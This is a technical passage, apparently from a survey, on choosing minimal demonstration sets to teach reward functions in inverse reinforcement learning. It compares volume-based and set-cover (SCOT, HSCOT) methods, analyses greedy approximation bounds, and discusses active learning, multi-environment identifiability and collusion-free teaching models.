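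Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that best separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones. Whether this avoids the edges depends on how the learner measures separation. Suppose both weights in the grid must lie between −1 and 1. If the learner maximizes the total margin, over the five cells, by which the teacher's action beats the next best one, it chooses weights of about −0.394 and −1. Their ratio is 2.539, so they are on the edge, and the learner is indifferent between the two routes from the top right. If the learner instead maximizes the smallest of the five margins, it chooses about −0.313 and −1, which is inside the class and gives zero loss.

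## Computing the smallest set of demonstrations

Once a teacher has chosen a behavioral equivalence class as the target, finding the smallest set of demonstrations is a search problem. The six-cell grid has five possible trajectories, so a teacher could check all 31 combinations of them. A 9-by-9 grid has 81 cells, and if each demonstration is one state-action pair, there are more than 10²⁴ combinations. A direct search would also have to run an IRL algorithm on each combination.

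The two algorithms in this section avoid the search by being greedy. At each step, they add the demonstration that helps most given those already chosen, and they never remove one. They differ in how they measure how much a demonstration helps.

### Cutting away volume

Cakmak and Lopes judge a demonstration by how much of the space of possible weights it rules out. Their algorithm starts from the true weights and computes the teacher's optimal policy. It then draws many random weight vectors from a box, such as the one where every entry lies between −1 and 1. (Without the box, the remaining weights would form an infinite cone.) The algorithm estimates the learner's remaining uncertainty as the fraction of these vectors that satisfy every half-space constraint from a set of demonstrations D.

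For each possible starting state, the algorithm temporarily adds to D the teacher's trajectory from that state and recomputes the fraction. It keeps the trajectory that leaves the smallest fraction, and repeats until the fraction falls below a threshold set by the user. If the teacher has several equally good actions, one starting state can lead to several trajectories. The algorithm then picks the starting state with the best average result, samples several trajectories from it and keeps the best one.

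In the six-cell grid, the box is a square. The algorithm picks the trajectory from the top right, which leaves 4.9% of the square, and no other trajectory can reduce this further.

Cakmak and Lopes ran the algorithm on four navigation tasks with three features each. In two tasks, the agent has to reach a star across two kinds of terrain, which carry the same penalty in one task and different penalties in the other. One trajectory was enough for each of these tasks. When the penalties differ, the trajectory starts where the long route over low-penalty terrain and the short route over high-penalty terrain are close in value, so the teacher's choice narrows down the ratio of the penalties a lot. The other two tasks have two targets, a star and a diamond. A single trajectory to the star is not enough there, because a learner could also explain it as avoiding the diamond.

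For comparison, Cakmak and Lopes trained the same learner on optimal trajectories from random starting states. It needed 16 times as many trajectories in the two terrain tasks, and 8 times as many in the two-target tasks, to choose the right action about as often. These maps are small, and the ratio could be much higher on a larger map with equally few critical junctions.

### Where volume goes wrong

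The remaining volume does not measure policy loss, and no single threshold suits every task. In Cakmak and Lopes's terrain tasks, the best demonstration left an uncertainty of 0.16 when the terrains had the same penalty and 0.0006 when their penalties differed. The algorithm might never stop on the first task with a threshold of 0.01, while a threshold of 0.2 could stop it on the second long before the learner knew which route to take.

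A worse problem arises when the teacher shows two optimal actions in the same state. Suppose the penalty for the shaded cell in the six-cell grid is exactly 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, and a larger version of the grid also has red cells. Both routes from the top right are then optimal, and the teacher shows both. One demonstration implies w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white and the other implies the reverse, so the learner concludes that w_shaded = 2.539·w_white. The weights that satisfy this equation form a plane in the three-dimensional box, and a plane has no volume, so random samples almost never land on it. The estimated uncertainty drops to zero and the algorithm stops, although the demonstrations have given the learner no information about red cells.

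Brown and Niekum, who pointed this out, add that the algorithm tends to select such pairs. Once D contains a state with two optimal actions, the best next trajectory by this measure is always one that returns to that state and takes the other action. In their example, the algorithm reported no uncertainty even though it had not demonstrated the start in the upper right corner. The problem does not arise when both routes have the same feature counts, because the difference between them is then zero and gives the learner no constraint.

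A teacher who always breaks ties the same way avoids the equation, but sampling still fails when there are many features. Each demonstration shrinks the remaining cone. When only about one weight vector in ten million still satisfies the constraints, a sample of ten million will often contain none. The estimated volume is then zero, and no further demonstration can lower it. Computing such volumes exactly is also intractable in high dimensions.

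### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), lists the half-spaces that define the policy's class instead of measuring volume. It then looks for a few demonstrations that together cover all of those half-spaces.

SCOT begins by computing the optimal policy and its feature counts. The counts satisfy

μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γ·E[μ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and μ(s′) is the feature counts from there under the teacher's policy. This is a system of linear equations, so the algorithm has to solve only one reinforcement learning problem, the one that gives the policy, and no IRL problems.

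The algorithm uses the feature counts to compute a half-space for every comparison between an optimal action and an alternative, then scales each half-space's normal vector to unit length so that duplicates can be identified. In the six-cell grid, removing the duplicates reduces the fifteen comparisons to four half-spaces: w_white ≤ 0 and the three upper limits on w_shaded.

The algorithm next uses linear programming to remove redundant constraints. To test w_shaded ≤ 0.1·w_white, it leaves that constraint out and maximizes w_shaded − 0.1·w_white subject to the others. The maximum is zero, so the other constraints already imply this one, and the algorithm deletes it. The same test on w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white gives a positive value, for instance when both weights are −1, so the algorithm keeps that constraint. One pass through the list leaves two half-spaces.

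SCOT then generates the teacher's trajectory from each starting state, or several if the policy is random, and finds which half-spaces on the list each trajectory covers. It picks the trajectory that covers the most remaining half-spaces, and repeats this until none are left. In the grid, the trajectory from the top right covers both half-spaces, so SCOT returns only that trajectory.

In the example with red cells, SCOT would continue after the tie, because the constraints on the red weight stay on its list until some trajectory covers them. SCOT may even select more demonstrations than necessary. When a tie confines the weights to a plane, different inequalities can be equivalent on that plane, but SCOT counts a constraint as covered only if a trajectory produces the version on its list.

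Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always terminates, but their proof assumes that the teacher can eventually demonstrate every optimal pair. If every episode in the grid started at the bottom middle, the half-space from the top right would stay on the list and the loop would never end. To avoid this, a practical version would have to drop the half-spaces that no available trajectory contains. For continuous environments, Brown and Niekum suggest sampling trajectories and covering only the half-spaces in those samples.

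Covering the list still allows weights at the edge of the class. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) excludes these weights by making the inequalities between optimal and suboptimal actions strict.

### The comparison on 20 grids

Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids. Every cell had one of eight features, the discount factor was 0.95, and each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The learner used Bayesian IRL with a high confidence parameter (α = 100) and acted on the most likely reward it found. They ran the volume method until no demonstration reduced its estimate, so that they didn't have to choose a threshold.

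| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant constraints kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
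| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | about 0 |

The volume method found smaller sets than SCOT because it stopped too early. After almost three hours of computation, its demonstrations still left the learner choosing the wrong action in about 15 of the 81 cells. SCOT took about a second, and its learner chose the wrong action in about one cell for every two grids. Each tenfold increase in samples let the volume method add between 1.3 and 1.8 pairs before it stopped. Even at 1.8 pairs per tenfold increase, it would need tens of thousands of times as many samples to reach SCOT's 17 pairs.

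Removing redundant constraints greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. When SCOT had to cover every half-space, including those already implied by others, it needed about 67 pairs, or four fifths of the grid, and the learner performed no better.

The comparison with random pairs is less favorable to SCOT than Brown and Niekum suggest. The two sets in the experiment were about the same size, although they write that SCOT needs significantly fewer pairs than random sampling. They drew 20 random pairs per grid, or roughly 17.7 without repeats. SCOT did improve accuracy, reducing the share of wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.7%. The mistakes after random teaching were mostly minor, since the policy loss was only 0.015, far below that of the volume method. The experiment does not show how many random pairs are needed to match SCOT.

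In these grids, a teacher limited to single pairs has to show the learner what to do in seventeen cells, about a fifth of the total.

### How the minimum grows

With two features, the class is a wedge in a plane. Unless there is an exact tie, at most two half-spaces are needed to define it, so two state-action pairs are enough regardless of the grid's size.

With three features, the class is a cone in space. A slice through it is a polygon, which can have any number of sides. Imagine n rooms, in each of which an agent has to take one of two boxes. Box A has the features (0, 0, 1) in every room. Box B in room i has the features (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 0), where the n angles are spaced evenly around a circle. The teacher's weights are (0, 0, 1), so box A is worth 1 and box B nothing, and the teacher always takes A. Room i then tells the learner that

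w₃ ≥ w₁·cos θᵢ + w₂·sin θᵢ.

With w₃ fixed at 1, these inequalities enclose the teacher's weights in a regular polygon with n sides. Every side is needed, because if the teacher skips a room, the learner can still choose weights just beyond that room's side, which would make it take the wrong box there.

If each episode consists of one room, the teacher needs n demonstrations to teach only three weights. If the agent walks through all n rooms in one episode, a single trajectory is enough. The number of state-action pairs is n in both cases. So once there are three or more features, the size of the environment limits the number of binding half-spaces, but the number of features does not. In a 9-by-9 grid with four actions and one optimal action per cell, for example, there are only 243 comparisons.

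More features still usually mean more demonstrations. Brown and Niekum varied the number of features on a 6-by-6 grid, using six-step trajectories and a teacher that always broke ties the same way. SCOT's demonstration sets grew with the number of features. The volume method's sets leveled off and even shrank slightly, and with ten or more features they were consistently too small.

### What the greedy method guarantees

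Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. This cannot be right as stated, because 1 − 1/e is about 0.63 and no complete cover can be smaller than the minimum.

The factor applies to a different problem, in which the teacher has a fixed budget, such as five trajectories, and tries to cover as many half-spaces as possible. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy choice covers at least 63% of what the best five would cover. *Separating Coverage and Submodular* (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, 2024) reports that this figure can be improved when the budget is a fixed fraction of all the available sets, but not in general. SCOT instead has to cover every half-space with as few trajectories as possible. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the two problems as duals. The same greedy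 procedure applies to both, with different stopping rules.

For the size of a complete cover, greedy uses at most H(k) times the minimum, where k is the largest number of half-spaces that any one trajectory covers and

H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k ≤ 1 + ln k.

With n half-spaces, k is at most n, so the factor is never more than 1 + ln n. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, gives a short proof. Each time greedy picks a trajectory, the half-spaces it newly covers share a weight of 1 equally, so the total weight is the number of trajectories picked. When i half-spaces of a trajectory in the smallest cover are still uncovered, greedy could pick that trajectory, so its actual pick must cover at least i new half-spaces and give each a weight of at most 1/i. The weights of the half-spaces in that trajectory therefore add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Summing over the trajectories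 in the smallest cover gives the bound.

*Greedy Approximation* (Mount, 2025) gives an example that shows how far apart the two guarantees are. It has 32 elements, which can stand for half-spaces, in two rows of 16. Two of the available trajectories cover one row each, so the minimum is two trajectories. Six others cover 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 elements without overlapping, and each of the first four takes half of its elements from each row. Greedy may start with the first of these six, which ties with the two row trajectories. Each row then has eight uncovered elements, so the row trajectories tie with the second of the six, and the ties continue at each later step. If every tie goes the wrong way, greedy chooses all six trajectories.

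After two picks, greedy has covered 24 of the 32 half-spaces, or 75%, above the guaranteed 63%. But its complete cover uses three times the minimum number of trajectories, within the bound of H(16), or about 3.4. Greedy can also exceed the minimum without ties. If the last two elements are removed, each row has 15, so greedy has to choose the crosswise trajectory every time and uses four trajectories when two would be enough.

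Such a case can arise in teaching, even with three features, if each of the 32 half-spaces has its own type of room from the polygon example and each of the eight trajectories has a separate corridor containing the types of room it should cover. The same construction turns any set cover problem into a teaching problem. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) cites a proof that no efficient algorithm can do appreciably better than a factor of ln n on set cover unless P = NP, so the same limit applies to finding small teaching sets. Ordinary environments may be much easier, and Mount notes that greedy covers do reasonably well on many practical problems. Larian and colleagues still use a greedy cover of half-spaces in their 2026 algorithm.

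In a grid with four actions, a single pair covers at most three half-spaces, so the correct bound is H(3), or about 1.83. SCOT's average of 17.16 pairs on the 20 grids is therefore at most 1.83 times the average minimum, which must lie between 9.4 and 17.16. The volume method's average of 8.45 is below this range, so its sets must have missed binding half-spaces on at least some of the grids.

Cakmak and Lopes also give a factor of 1 − 1/e for their greedy algorithm, and this one applies to a fixed number of demonstrations. They state it for the negative of the remaining volume, which taken literally would mean that the algorithm leaves less volume than the best set. The argument does work for the volume removed, but the resulting guarantee is weak for a teacher. If the best five demonstrations would remove 99.9% of the volume, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to remove only about 63%,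 so the learner could be left with more than a third of the original volume.

### A benchmark for learners that ask

In active IRL, the learner chooses the state in which the teacher demonstrates. Any learner that chooses its own queries, including this one, needs at least as many demonstrations as the smallest teaching set contains to identify a policy with certainty. Brown and Niekum used SCOT to estimate how close existing active IRL strategies come to this minimum. SCOT can't itself be used for active learning because it requires the optimal policy in advance.

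Brown and Niekum ran the test on 100 random 10-by-10 grids with ten features. For each question, the learner named a starting state, and the teacher answered with an optimal trajectory of 20 steps. After each answer, the learner computed the most probable reward, and Brown and Niekum measured the policy loss. Under one strategy, the learner asked about the state where it was least certain which action the teacher would take. Under another, it looked for the trajectory that it expected to change its beliefs about the reward most. Under a third, it asked about the state where its current best guess risked the largest loss, measured at the 95th percentile under its beliefs.

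All the strategies did about equally well on the first few questions. Later, asking about the most uncertain action was no better than asking at random, while the other two strategies did better. The risk-based strategy came close to SCOT's sequence, and Brown and Niekum conclude that it approaches the lower bound on the number of queries.

But SCOT's sequence only approximates that lower bound, because a greedy cover can be larger than the smallest one. With 20 steps and three alternatives per step, one trajectory can cover up to 60 half-spaces, and the greedy cover is then guaranteed to be at most about 4.7 times as large as the smallest. A particular learner may also do well before the demonstrations cover every half-space. In the earlier example, the learner knows that the shaded cell costs between 0.5 and 10. If the true cost is 2, teaching every consistent learner takes two pairs, but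 a learner that always guesses the middle of the remaining range needs only one. After seeing the teacher go left from the top right, it knows the cost is at most 2.539, guesses about 1.52, and behaves correctly everywhere. A good active strategy could therefore beat SCOT's curve without contradicting any theorem.

Later work on active IRL has mostly compared strategies with one another. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested questions chosen for their expected information about the reward on two kinds of small grid. These questions beat random ones and two strategies based on uncertainty about values or actions, but the experiments did not compare them with an optimal teaching set. One of the uncertainty-based strategies failed completely on a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. Every action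 in that cell is equally good, so the teacher's choice there is always unpredictable, and the strategy selected only questions about that cell. The learner learned more from a question answered with a whole trajectory, about nine state-action pairs long, than from a question about one state, but less than from nine questions about separate states. The better kind of question therefore depended on whether questions or pairs were counted, although on the grid with only a few kinds of cell, most of the information about the reward came from a handful of states.

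Informative demonstrations can also test an agent that has already learned. Brown and colleagues asked a robot what it would do in each state along SCOT's trajectories, and counted any suboptimal answer as a failure. On random grids, these tests were nearly always right about whether the robot's policy was optimal, and they needed fewer questions than a test that asked about every state where a bad action would lose a lot of reward. Some questions were still redundant, because a trajectory passes through uninformative states on its way to informative ones. Asking only about the states that produce the binding half-spaces made the tests shorter but let more misaligned robots pass.

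## Teaching across several environments and with other kinds of feedback

A teaching set that is perfect in one environment can fail in another. In the six-cell grid, one trajectory from the top right teaches the right behavior everywhere, but it puts no upper limit on the penalty for the shaded cell. A learner that settles on weights of −1 and −100 still behaves optimally there. In a grid where the detour around the shaded cell passes through 20 white cells, counting the start and the exit, the same learner takes the detour. Under the true weights, this incurs a penalty of 8.78, while going through the shaded cell would incur only 5.41.

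More demonstrations in the six-cell grid can't prevent this, because weights of −1 and −100 are consistent with all of them. The teacher needs other grids. If the detour has seven white cells instead of five, the teacher still takes it, so the shaded cell's penalty must be at least 3.786 times a white cell's. If the detour has nine, the teacher cuts through, so the penalty is at most 4.795 times a white cell's.

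Larian and colleagues prove a related result that covers every kind of feedback. Let V₁ be the space spanned by the differences in feature counts between all pairs of trajectories that are possible in an environment M₁. If another environment M₂ has differences outside V₁, some reward weights satisfy every constraint that unlimited feedback in M₁ could provide but violate a constraint from M₂.

The proof constructs such weights using a direction u that is perpendicular to everything in V₁ but not to all the differences in M₂. Adding a multiple of u to w\* leaves the difference in value between any two trajectories in M₁ unchanged, so no feedback there can reveal the change. In M₂, a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses one of the teacher's preferences. For example, if M₁ has only white cells, u is the direction of the shaded weight, and a learner taught in M₁ cannot tell whether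 that weight is −4, −2 or even +10.

Larian and colleagues compare two small grids with different layouts of white and gray cells. Every reward that fits the optimal demonstrations in the first grid also fits those in the second, but not the reverse. Teaching in the first, more informative grid therefore works for both, while teaching only in the second can leave the learner with a reward that fails in the first. These grids don't quite illustrate the theorem, because when a grid has an exit and cells of both colors, its trajectories normally span the whole two-dimensional space of weights, and the theorem's condition then can't hold. The ambiguity arises because optimal demonstrations in the second grid give looser half-spaces, as with the five-cell and seven-cell detours. Such ambiguity seems to be common. Across 200 random six-cell layouts, the set of remaining rewards varied greatly in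 size and was typically larger in layouts with more gray cells.

Features at least restrict how a reward can differ between environments. For unrestricted rewards, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a learner's reward can be indistinguishable from the true one in training, yet take any value for actions whose outcomes are different in deployment.

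### What several environments can identify

How much of the reward a learner can recover from several environments depends on what it observes in each. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. They prove that if the reward depends only on the state and episodes never end, the learner can recover the reward to any accuracy, except for its scale and an added constant.

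In their strongest setting, the learner can choose the transition probabilities and sees the agent's whole policy in each environment. It first finds the best state by repeatedly pairing up the remaining candidates and letting the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in, which halves the number of candidates each round. It finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The agent's choice shows whether the state's reward is above or below the gamble's average reward, and the learner can run a binary search on α for all states at once.

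The number of environments needed grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, that is about 20 environments, each revealing 100 state-action pairs. As in the threshold example, a teacher who already knew the reward wouldn't have to search for it, so four environments would be enough. One would let the agent move from any state to the best one, and another would let it move to the worst. The third would offer a gamble slightly better than each state, and the fourth would offer one slightly worse.

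Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The learner greedily picked mazes to shrink the volume of possible rewards, much as Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm picks demonstrations. After the learner had seen the agent's policy in 25 mazes, its largest error for any cell averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random selection methods. With a single maze, even the best result had an error above 5.

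Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments, because their learner also observes how often the agent makes each mistake. The agent follows a softmax policy, and the learner knows the exact probability of every action and how random the agent is. In one environment, every reward of the form

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

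explains the policy π, where λ is the degree of randomness and v assigns any number to each state. This is the ambiguity from shaping again. The agent's choices combine immediate rewards with the value of what comes later, and v can shift reward between the two. A second environment with different transitions, or an agent with a different discount factor, combines them differently and lets the learner separate them. If the two cases differ enough, the learner recovers the reward up to an added constant, even if the reward depends on actions as well as states. It also recovers the scale, which Amin and Singh's learner cannot.

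In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) gave an easily checked condition for whether environments differ enough, based on the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities. They also proved that no number of environments is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A reward for sunshine then adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects the agent's choices. This ambiguity matters only if the agent is placed in an environment where it can influence the weather.

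Both results assume exact action probabilities, which a small teaching set can't provide. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one of which is rewarding. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes, and in the other they have almost none. The pair satisfies the rank condition, but the opposite reward explains the behavior in both environments nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment where the agent can control its movements, a learner with the opposite reward heads for the wrong state. The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetectable.

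### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

Demonstrations are not the only way to teach a reward. A teacher can also compare two trajectories, correct one that the agent has produced, or stop the agent partway. Larian and colleagues write all of these as half-space constraints. If an error-free teacher prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to ξ⁻, then

w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

where Φ(ξ) is the discounted feature total of ξ. For an emergency stop, ξ⁻ is the trajectory the agent would have completed, and ξ⁺ is the same trajectory up to the stop, with the agent staying where it is from then on. The six-cell grid shows what each kind of feedback can add.

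| Feedback | Example from the top right | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The teacher takes the detour | w_white ≤ 0 and w_shaded ≤ 2.539·w_white |
| Comparison | The teacher prefers a slow route of seven white cells to the straight route | w_shaded ≤ 3.786·w_white |
| Correction | The agent spends eight steps on white cells, and the teacher replaces this with the straight route | w_shaded ≥ 4.317·w_white |
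| Emergency stop | The teacher stops an agent that was going to enter the shaded cell and stay there | w_shaded ≤ w_white |

The comparison in the table gives the learner the same information as a demonstration in the grid with a seven-cell detour. The teacher doesn't need that grid, because a trajectory in the original grid can waste two steps by bumping into a wall. Comparisons with routes that spend two steps in the shaded cell would narrow the ratio of the penalties to between 3.96 and 4.05. Optimal demonstrations can't do this, because they never include such routes.

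When Larian and colleagues gave the learner five random queries of one type in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Each demonstration was a whole trajectory, which can yield several half-spaces for every state it visits, while each of the other queries yields only one half-space.

With unlimited queries, comparisons narrow the set of possible reward functions most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations can't narrow the reward weights beyond the policy's behavioral equivalence class, which is the set of weights under which that policy is optimal. Comparisons can, because they can also rank two bad trajectories or two that start in different states. Corrections can rank bad trajectories too, but only when both start in the same state. Stops narrow the set least because they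 only compare a trajectory with its own beginning.

Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons are at least as informative as any of the other types of feedback, since comparisons can provide every constraint that the others do. To prove that comparisons are strictly more informative, they have to assume that the environment allows some ranking that the other feedback doesn't imply.

In the test with budgets of 1 to 20 queries, demonstrations did better than comparisons at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 or more. But demonstrating a whole trajectory and choosing between two each counted as one query, however much work each took. A single demonstration already left a narrow range of weights, and later ones changed it little, so one demonstration taught about as much as 15 comparisons in this grid. If demonstrating took a person more than 15 times as long as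 comparing, comparisons would be the faster way to teach.

The types of feedback also miss different things. *MAVRL* (2026), which introduces a method for learning from several types at once, reports that in a grid world, demonstrations gave confident estimates along the teacher's paths but left large areas uncertain. Preferences between trajectories covered more of the grid, but could lead the learner to assign a high reward to cells that the agent merely passed through often. Stops marked the bad areas without showing where to go. The reward learned from all of these together, along with ratings, was close to the true one.

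### Hierarchical SCOT

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to choose both environments and feedback. Their algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), lists every distinct half-space that the available feedback could produce in any training environment. It greedily picks environments until the feedback available in them can produce every half-space on the list. Then it greedily picks feedback from those environments until the list is covered.

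This order prioritizes using few environments over using little feedback, so HSCOT would choose one environment that needs ten demonstrations over two that need one each. That makes sense if environments are hard to set up. As described, HSCOT also removes duplicate half-spaces but not redundant ones, although removing redundant ones made SCOT's sets much smaller.

Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT on 6-by-6 grids and on LavaMiniGrid, where an agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. They generated 50 environments per domain, held out 10 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same amount of feedback at random across the training environments. In the held-out environments, HSCOT's learner had no policy loss in the grids and almost none in LavaMiniGrid with any type of feedback. Uniform teaching did worse in every case.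 Emergency stops were the weakest type of feedback for HSCOT, leaving an average loss of 0.188 in maps of all 50 LavaMiniGrid environments, while the other types left none. But with uniform teaching in LavaMiniGrid, stops worked better than comparisons, because they tended to happen just before the agent entered lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

| Environments used for demonstrations | HSCOT | Uniform teaching |
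|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| LavaMiniGrid | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Judging by these counts, the teaching sets were probably very small. Random draws from 40 training environments would reach 5.2 different ones on average after only five or six demonstrations, so HSCOT must have used a new environment for most of its demonstrations in GridWorld. Uniform teaching used slightly more environments and still did worse, so variety alone doesn't explain HSCOT's better results. The tests don't show whether the choice of environments or the choice of feedback mattered more, because the baseline chose both at random.

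HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the true weights and the dynamics of every training environment. The learner must also know these dynamics, and the environments must share the same features. Larian and colleagues also assume that the training and test environments come from the same distribution, so teaching the learner well in the training environments is a reasonable way to prepare it for the test environments.

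Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that last assumption. Their learner has no teacher to choose for it, so it asks for demonstrations in the environment it expects to reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. They prove that its loss in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trajectories. The second comes from reward differences that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments can reveal, so more demonstrations do not reduce it.

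In a test with 100 random mazes, one version of this learner needed 20 trajectories to reach a given worst-case loss when it chose the mazes itself, compared with 100 when it cycled through them in turn. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed the learner that all reachable cells had the same reward. In another test, where all environments revealed the same information about the reward, choosing between them gave no advantage.

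## Coding tricks and the definitions that rule them out

All the counts so far assume that the learner concludes only what the demonstrations support. If the teacher and learner can agree on a code beforehand, one example is enough to teach almost any target. They number the possible examples and the hypotheses, and let the i-th example stand for the i-th hypothesis. This works whatever the structure of the class, and the learner can ignore the labels. Kirkpatrick and colleagues give this as an example of unfair collusion, and researchers call such arrangements coding tricks. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (Simon, 2022) mentions a more extreme version, in which the teacher encodes a formula or a whole neural network in the sequence of examples.

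Goldman and Kearns require a teaching set to work for every consistent learner. This rules out such codes, but some simple classes then need very large teaching sets. Later definitions give the learner more freedom and are meant to rule out codes in other ways.

### A start state that names a reward

Coding tricks are easy to build with rewards. Suppose the learner in the six-cell grid knows that each white cell has a reward of −1 and that the shaded cell has a reward of either −2 or −4. The best route depends on the shaded cell's reward only when starting from the top right. Under either reward, the best move is up from the bottom left and left from the bottom middle. The teacher and learner agree that a demonstration starting at the bottom left means −4 and one starting at the bottom middle means −2.

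Every action in these demonstrations is optimal at both prices, so a learner that doesn't know the code and only checks the half-space constraints can't tell the prices apart. A Bayesian learner would even lean slightly toward the wrong price after seeing a demonstration that starts at the bottom middle. With even prior odds and a confidence parameter of 1, it would give the price of 4 a probability of 54%, because a teacher is slightly more likely to avoid the shaded cell when its price is higher.

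Unlike optimal demonstrations, the code also works when no episode can start at the top right, the only place where the behaviors differ. It could also distinguish a penalty of 4 from a penalty of 5, although both lead to the same behavior everywhere in the grid. With five starting cells, one trajectory could encode any of five penalties.

### The Goldman-Mathias condition

Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used definition of collusion in 1996. A teacher T assigns to each hypothesis h a finite set T(h) of correctly labeled examples, and a learner L maps any set of labeled examples to a hypothesis. The pair succeeds if L(T(h)) = h for every h in the class. It is *collusion-free* if

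L(S) = L(T(h)) for every h and every set S that contains T(h) and is consistent with h.

In other words, once the learner has reached the right answer, further true examples never change its mind.

Two hypotheses h and h′ *clash* if T(h) is consistent with h′ and T(h′) is consistent with h. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that a successful, collusion-free learner exists for T exactly when no two hypotheses clash.

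In one direction of the proof, if h and h′ clash, the union of their teaching sets is consistent with both. A collusion-free learner must then output h because the union contains T(h), and must also output h′ because the union contains T(h′), which is a contradiction.

Conversely, if no two hypotheses clash, we can build the learner as follows. Given a set S, it returns a hypothesis that is consistent with S and whose teaching set lies inside S. At most one hypothesis qualifies. If two hypotheses h and h′ did, T(h′) would be part of S and therefore consistent with h, and T(h) would likewise be consistent with h′, so they would clash. The learner therefore returns h when given T(h), and still returns h if more examples consistent with h are added.

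The start-state code fails this test. Both trajectories are optimal at both prices, so the two teaching sets clash. A teacher who has shown the signal for 4 could add a demonstration that starts from the bottom middle, which is also optimal, and the learner would then have both signals. Whichever price the learner then chooses, adding the second signal would overturn a correct conclusion if the other price were the true one.

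Changing one demonstration fixes the scheme. For a penalty of 4, the teacher now starts at the top right and takes the detour, while for a penalty of 2 it still starts at the bottom middle. These sets don't conflict, because the detour would be a mistake at a penalty of 2. The learner assumes a penalty of 2 until it sees the detour, so the teacher could skip the demonstration from the bottom middle and show nothing. The condition therefore allows the learner to have a default.

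The definition treats the examples as a set, which leaves no room for codes based on their order.

### Four sets in a circle

Kirkpatrick and colleagues illustrate the savings with four hypotheses over the points 1 to 4: {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}. Every point belongs to exactly two of the sets, so any single example, positive or negative, leaves two hypotheses. The teaching dimension is 2.

A no-clash teacher needs only one positive example per set, the first member listed: 1 for {1,2}, 2 for {2,3}, 3 for {3,4} and 4 for {4,1}. The example 2 also fits {1,2}, but the teacher shows 1 for that set, and 1 is not in {2,3}. The same holds for the other neighbors around the circle, and opposite sets share no points. The *no-clash teaching dimension* (NCTD), the smallest worst-case number of examples per set that a no-clash teacher can achieve, is therefore 1.

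The learner must prefer {2,3} to {1,2} when it sees 2, {3,4} to {2,3} when it sees 3, {4,1} to {3,4} when it sees 4, and {1,2} to {4,1} when it sees 1. These preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking of the four sets could produce them.

### Models between the classical and the no-clash

Two other models require such a ranking. Zilles and colleagues introduced *recursive teaching* in 2011. In each round, it removes the hypotheses that are easiest to teach among those remaining, and later rounds no longer have to rule them out. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, write the remaining classes as C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on, starting with the whole class, and define the recursive teaching dimension as

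RTD(C) = max over rounds t of (size of the smallest teaching set for any hypothesis in Cₜ).

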